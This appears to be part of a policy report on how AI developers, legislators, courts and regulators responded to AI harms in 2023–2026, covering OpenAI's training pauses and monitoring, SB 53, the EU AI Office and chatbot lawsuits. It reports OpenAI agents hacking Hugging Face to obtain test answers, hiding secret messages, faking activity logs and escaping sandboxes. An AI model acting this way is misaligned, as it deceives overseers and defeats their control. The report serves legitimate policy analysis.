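OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has a "critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached that level. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). As with Opus 4, an uncertain result was enough to trigger the policy.

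Other OpenAI models had hacked Hugging Face earlier that summer, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the hack and Astra's test results. It reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, and that the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

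OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't been monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools. It extended monitoring to all such reinforcement-learning runs and tests for models at least as capable as its model Sol. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. Committing that much computation is stronger evidence of a real change than a new policy document would be.

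Nobody can separate the threshold's effect from the hack's. Astra wasn't involved in the attack, so the threshold could have delayed Astra even without the hack. But a company whose software has just broken into another company has legal, commercial and reputational reasons to tighten security, whatever its framework requires.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. But that month Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two companies were subject to the same laws and had similar incidents, which suggests that the decision to pause depended heavily on the company, though differences in their models and safeguards may have justified different decisions.

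OpenAI's new defences soon failed, and its agents again escaped from a supposedly secure environment on the weekend of 19 September (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). In response, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The immediate cause this time was an observed failure, and no law required the company to stop.

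In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a new approach in which models train in an offline imitation of the internet. The company had its strongest models attack the barriers around this environment, and they found ways to escape isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between separate tasks. OpenAI says it resumed training with stronger defences. By November it could halt a job's output within 35 seconds. These measures change what a model can reach during development, which a rule that applies only at release would not affect. They also need repeated testing, because the August measures had sounded thorough too.

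### SB 53 and the summer hacks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office confirmed that the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the law's threshold.

The gap exists because the law excludes evaluations. Developers must report dangerous deception by a model only when it happens outside an evaluation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack. The agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like dangerous deception. But they did it to obtain the answers to an internal cybersecurity test, so the worst behaviour took place during an evaluation. The exclusion makes sense when a laboratory deliberately tempts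 a model to deceive it, but much less sense once the model has entered another company's servers.

The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to publish them and to let in investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The investigators' remit covered only the 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had acknowledged irregular activity in May.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring some of its test runs, but a yearly audit could have missed a problem that developed within weeks. Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53.

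SB 53 has produced published frameworks, a reporting channel and protection for whistleblowers, but no documented change to a model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack, which could eventually produce more. New York's RAISE Act has no enforcement record because it is not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. It may have a gap similar to California's.

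### The EU AI Office's first requests

European law seems to have reached further. A Euractiv report, linked in the outlet's later *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, said that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. Legal experts still dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

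The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and training-data summaries (TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026)). Providers can be fined for misleading answers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

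The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more than the documents they had volunteered. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A month earlier, a Commission spokesman had warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU hasn't publicly used those powers on a model.

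It is hard to credit the office with OpenAI's changes, because the company announced its August pause before the first requests went out, and the September pause followed a new escape. Regulators may still have influenced both decisions, since OpenAI knew that the EU's powers would begin on 2 August and may have wanted to act before it was forced to. So far the requests have led to answers and further questions, but no documented change to a model or its release. Four months is a short time for a unit with 36 staff, and detailed answers could give it grounds for stronger action later.

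### Who can loosen a threshold

Critics of company thresholds object that the company writes the rule, runs the test and can change either when the result is inconvenient. They can point to OpenAI, which changed its framework in 2025 so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar ones (Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*). They can also point to Anthropic, which in February 2026 withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's ability to control them.

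Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue. This is a real weakness of any promise that binds only one company. But the argument is also convenient for a company under commercial pressure, and it would justify weakening almost any safeguard that rivals don't share.

Defenders of the current approach reply that these promises are no longer just voluntary. SB 53 requires the largest developers to implement the safety protocols they disclose, and the attorney general can enforce that requirement, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A developer that publishes a safeguard but doesn't implement it can face a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives outsiders a standard for judging the company's conduct that they didn't have when Anthropic released Opus 4.

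However, the law lets developers set and change their own standards. Suppose a developer's framework says it will restrict any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test, and a new model scores 65. Releasing the model without restrictions would break the law. But the developer could raise the limit to 70, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and release the model legally. Any pressure against the change would have to come from customers, journalists and politicians.

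OpenAI also has some choice over which promises go into the legal document. In May 2026, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its legal duties, separate from the Preparedness Framework that slowed Astra. The new framework says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI says that the two together describe its practices, so a regulator could argue that it should be held to both. If a court disagreed, OpenAI could weaken the threshold that slowed Astra without breaching its legal framework.

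Anthropic's February change is the closest thing to a test of the reply. SB 53 had been in force for at least a month, and the company still publicly dropped one of its most demanding commitments.

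## Lawsuits and regulators' orders over harm

Company thresholds and SB 53 mostly concern harm that hasn't happened yet. Once a product has hurt somebody, the victim's family can sue, and a regulator may be able to order the company to stop. The best-known AI cases of this kind followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets users talk to millions of invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of them. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

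| Date | Lawsuits and official action | Change to Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Crisis-line pop-up, stricter filtering for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | Separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | | Reports to parents on time spent and characters used |
| May 2025 | Court lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
| September 2025 | FTC questions seven chatbot companies | |
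| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Two-hour daily limit for minors |
| 25 November 2025 | | Open-ended chat ends for users identified as under 18 |
| January 2026 | Companies agree to settle with Garcia and other families; Kentucky sues | |
| October 2026 | Garcia's case formally ends; company files for bankruptcy | |

Garcia's lawsuit is the most likely cause of the first changes. They came on the day she sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, and almost a year before the FTC's inquiry. But the suit and the publicity about it came at the same time, so nobody can tell which worried the company more.

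Character.AI's pop-up was supposed to appear when a user mentioned suicide or self-harm (TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*). When Futurism journalists tested it, it rarely appeared, even after they urgently declared suicidal intent, and it had hardly improved weeks later.

Character.AI announced its model for teenagers on 12 December (Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024)). OODA Loop reports that the company had developed it over the previous month, so work probably began after Garcia sued but before the Texas families did. The model had tighter limits on romantic content, and minors could no longer rewrite a character's replies. The company made this change to its system's output within two months of a lawsuit and without a court order.

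### The ruling on product liability

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability to go ahead, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress (MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025)). She held that Character.AI was a product for the product liability claims as far as the alleged defects were in the app's design, such as missing age checks, and not in the ideas its characters expressed.

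In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman also argues that design choices are protected expression, and that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks that the government couldn't constitutionally require. The argument about age checks became weaker in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography websites.

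The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue. The parties settled before a trial, so the court never decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, says the case was formally dismissed in October 2026.

### Why Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

It is harder to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the November 2025 ban. When the company announced the ban, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, in a statement that Boyle quotes. It didn't credit the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to.

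Character.AI's ban came seven weeks after the FTC's orders and about two weeks after California enacted SB 243, which requires crisis referrals but doesn't bar minors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), the Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors was only a day old. The bill is therefore very unlikely to have prompted the months of planning behind the company's ban, although the company may have expected it.

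These pressures were also linked to the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a court notice in which state attorneys general say that several of them began investigating after a 2024 wrongful-death suit. In *AI chatbots are harming young people. Regulators are scrambling to keep up* (Nolan, 2025), Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, says the suits were partly intended to create regulatory pressure. If they did create it, they deserve some credit even for changes the company made to satisfy regulators.

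The FTC questioned seven companies, and Character.AI went further than the others that autumn. Meta, for example, promised tools to let parents block its AI characters. The inquiry alone therefore doesn't explain Character.AI's ban. The company also faced several suits over minors and sold little besides companionship, and either could be the reason.

### Evasion, and the design for adults

The ban applies only to users the company recognises as minors. Shortly before it took effect, the Welsh government's guide on Hwb warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. Character.AI introduced an age-assurance system along with the ban, but the Kentucky Attorney General (2026), whose state is suing the company, alleges that children can still reach open-ended chats and that the workarounds are widely known. Nobody seems to have published an independent test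 of how many minors the system misses.

Critics also object to timing and scope. Every change in the table came after Setzer's death, and the ban came 21 months after it. Jain called the ban a "good first step" but said it left in place the features that make people emotionally dependent, and that these affect adults too (Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

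The lawsuits and the regulators' questions changed who could use Character.AI much more clearly than how it treated vulnerable adults. In the 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI and Replika averaged about three times as many harmful behaviours per conversation as four general chatbots.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. A week after the suit, it promised to add parental controls within a month, and it released them on 29 September.

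Here too, the order of events suggests that the lawsuit and its publicity prompted OpenAI to act. The company promised the controls before the FTC sent its orders and before the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to it about Raine's death. But 44 attorneys general had already warned chatbot makers in late August. The California and Delaware officials also had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure itself, and this may have kept the company to its schedule.

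The controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. The *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested them within days and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. An alert about a conversation on self-harm took about a day to arrive. This was one journalist's test of a new product, but the workaround is possible because of the design, since the controls work only on an account the parent knows about.

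In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate from ChatGPT users' behaviour whether they are under 18, and to apply stricter limits if they seem to be. Adults misjudged as minors can verify their age. The system doesn't depend on parents or on users giving their real birthday, but outsiders can't easily measure its errors because they would need a large group of teenagers using ChatGPT normally.

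OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is accurate, it is a reason to doubt that referrals alone are enough.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Officials acted much faster over Grok's image tool, partly because anyone on the social network X could see the harm. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress real people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

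On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The same day, X said it had stopped all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission began its own proceedings on 26 January. Because so many authorities acted within days of a public outcry, nobody can attribute X's change to any one of them.

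Reuters then tested whether the restrictions worked. Its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person pictured hadn't consented.

| Test period | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The fall could be due to chance in samples this small. But Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in the same large numbers, so the restrictions had some effect on what appeared on X. Someone using Grok privately could often still get the image. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same kind of request, so a stricter safeguard was technically possible.

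The national blocks restricted access almost immediately, but Indonesia and Malaysia lifted theirs within weeks, after X promised improvements. The EU's ban on systems that generate such images took effect much later, on 2 December 2026.

### Cruise's suspended permits

Grok needed no licence before its launch. California's driverless taxis did, so the state had an easy way to stop them.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a safety driver. It said the cars posed an unreasonable risk and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise hadn't initially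 shown it footage of the dragging.

Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other state. It then recalled 950 cars to change the software that controls what they do after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The order changed only who could ride in the cars, but Cruise couldn't expect to return without fixing the software. The department didn't have to prove in court that Cruise was negligent or wait for the injured woman to sue. Waymo, a competitor with its own permits, kept operating, so passengers could still take driverless taxis. Nobody seems to have measured how safely the rides that replaced Cruise's were driven, so it isn't clear whether the suspension made San Francisco's streets safer.

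### SafeRent's tenant scores

A lawsuit can also change a system that kills no one but harms many people slightly. SafeRent sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, lost a flat because of her score, although a government housing voucher would have covered much of the rent. She and other applicants sued in 2022, arguing that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by giving too much weight to credit history and ignoring the vouchers.

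SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled for about $2.3 million, and a judge approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation has validated it for fairness. Landlords still receive the credit and rental history behind the score and can reject applicants because of that history. The settlement changed the output SafeRent gives landlords, but there is no published evidence that more voucher holders found homes.

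The case was possible because Louis learned why she had been rejected, as few people in her position do.

### How quickly and how far the products changed

| Product | Main pressure | Time to a substantial change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Lawsuits, then regulators | 7 weeks for a teenage model, 13 months for the chat ban | Outputs and access for known minors |
| ChatGPT | Lawsuit and publicity | 5 weeks for parental controls, 5 months for age prediction | Outputs and access for known or suspected minors |
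| Grok | Publicity, national blocks, investigations | About 3 weeks | Public outputs; private ones only partly |
| Cruise | Permit suspension | 22 days after the crash | Access, then the driving software |
| SafeRent | Class action | 30 months | Scores for voucher holders |

All five companies made changes beyond their paperwork, but none of the cases produced a measurement of harm before and after those changes. Deaths by suicide have many causes, and even a safeguard that prevented several a year would have no detectable effect on national statistics.

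SafeRent was the slowest to change, but its settlement binds it for five years. The chatbot companies acted faster but could still reverse most of their changes. The attorneys general complained that Character.AI's ban was voluntary and that a future owner could reverse it. The company was looking for a new owner eleven months after the ban began.

### The bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In one court filing, it blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company also admitted its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.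 The lawsuits were therefore at most a contributing cause of the bankruptcy.

The sale shows how little money would have been available for later victims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the first bid at $24.7 million. The two bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts, and it also has to cover the costs of the bankruptcy.

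The company also asked to sell its assets free of existing claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). If the court agrees, someone the chatbot harmed in 2025 would generally have to claim a share of what is left and couldn't pursue the new owner. More money was available in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, when Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, and much of that went to shareholders.

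Shavell's theory predicts that a firm with few assets will take too little care. Character.AI's conduct before the lawsuits fits this prediction, since it launched without the protections it later added. The prediction fits less well after the lawsuits, when Character.AI restricted minors more severely than the far richer OpenAI did. Legal fees, bad publicity and the risk of losing investors may have mattered more to Character.AI than the size of an eventual judgment.

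Courts can reduce the problem of defendants who can't pay damages by also holding a wealthier supplier liable. Judge Conway let Garcia argue that Google was responsible as a component maker, and Google joined the settlement. Goldman warns that this could make any model developer liable for whatever another company builds with its model, and that developers might respond by refusing to supply other companies. That would hurt small firms most, but developers could instead check their customers' safeguards.

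Whether the restrictions on minors last now depends partly on the buyer. The states asked for age checks that don't rely on a stated birthday, limits on minors' open-ended chats and a ban on characters posing as doctors or therapists. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of their nine conditions in the standard contract for bidders. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety standards and won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December and could still add conditions.

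### Harm that nobody can prove

Even a wealthy company pays nothing if the victim can't prove what caused the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 in every million users of a chatbot would die by suicide in a year anyway, and that the chatbot raises this to 130, causing 30 deaths. For any one of the 130 families, the statistical chance that the chatbot was responsible is 30 ÷ 130, or 23%. American civil courts usually require a probability above 50%, so all 130 families could lose if statistics were their only evidence. Statistics alone would be enough only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

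Chat records can give a family much stronger evidence than statistics, because they may show that a chatbot encouraged a particular person on a particular night. This is one reason these cases got as far as they did. The presumptions of causation in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive could also help. Neither helps when no victim can be identified, such as when thousands of chatbots make public debate slightly less accurate or a million users slightly lonelier.

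### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, but it works only if insurers will sell it. Since January 2026, standard forms from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, have let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering company directors and professional errors. These exclusions are optional, so they don't show how many businesses have lost cover.

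Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by a chatbot or other AI tool performing worse than expected. Armilla tests a system before insuring it, which could give companies a reason to improve their products. Such policies suit errors that are frequent, small and easy to count.

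The largest developers have trouble getting enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. Insurers can absorb one very large claim, but they fear that a fault in a single widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

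Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Total coverage is about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount, so fear of lawsuits gives an operator little reason to prevent the worst accidents. The United States relies on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prevent those. The commission licenses every reactor before it starts and can order it to shut down.
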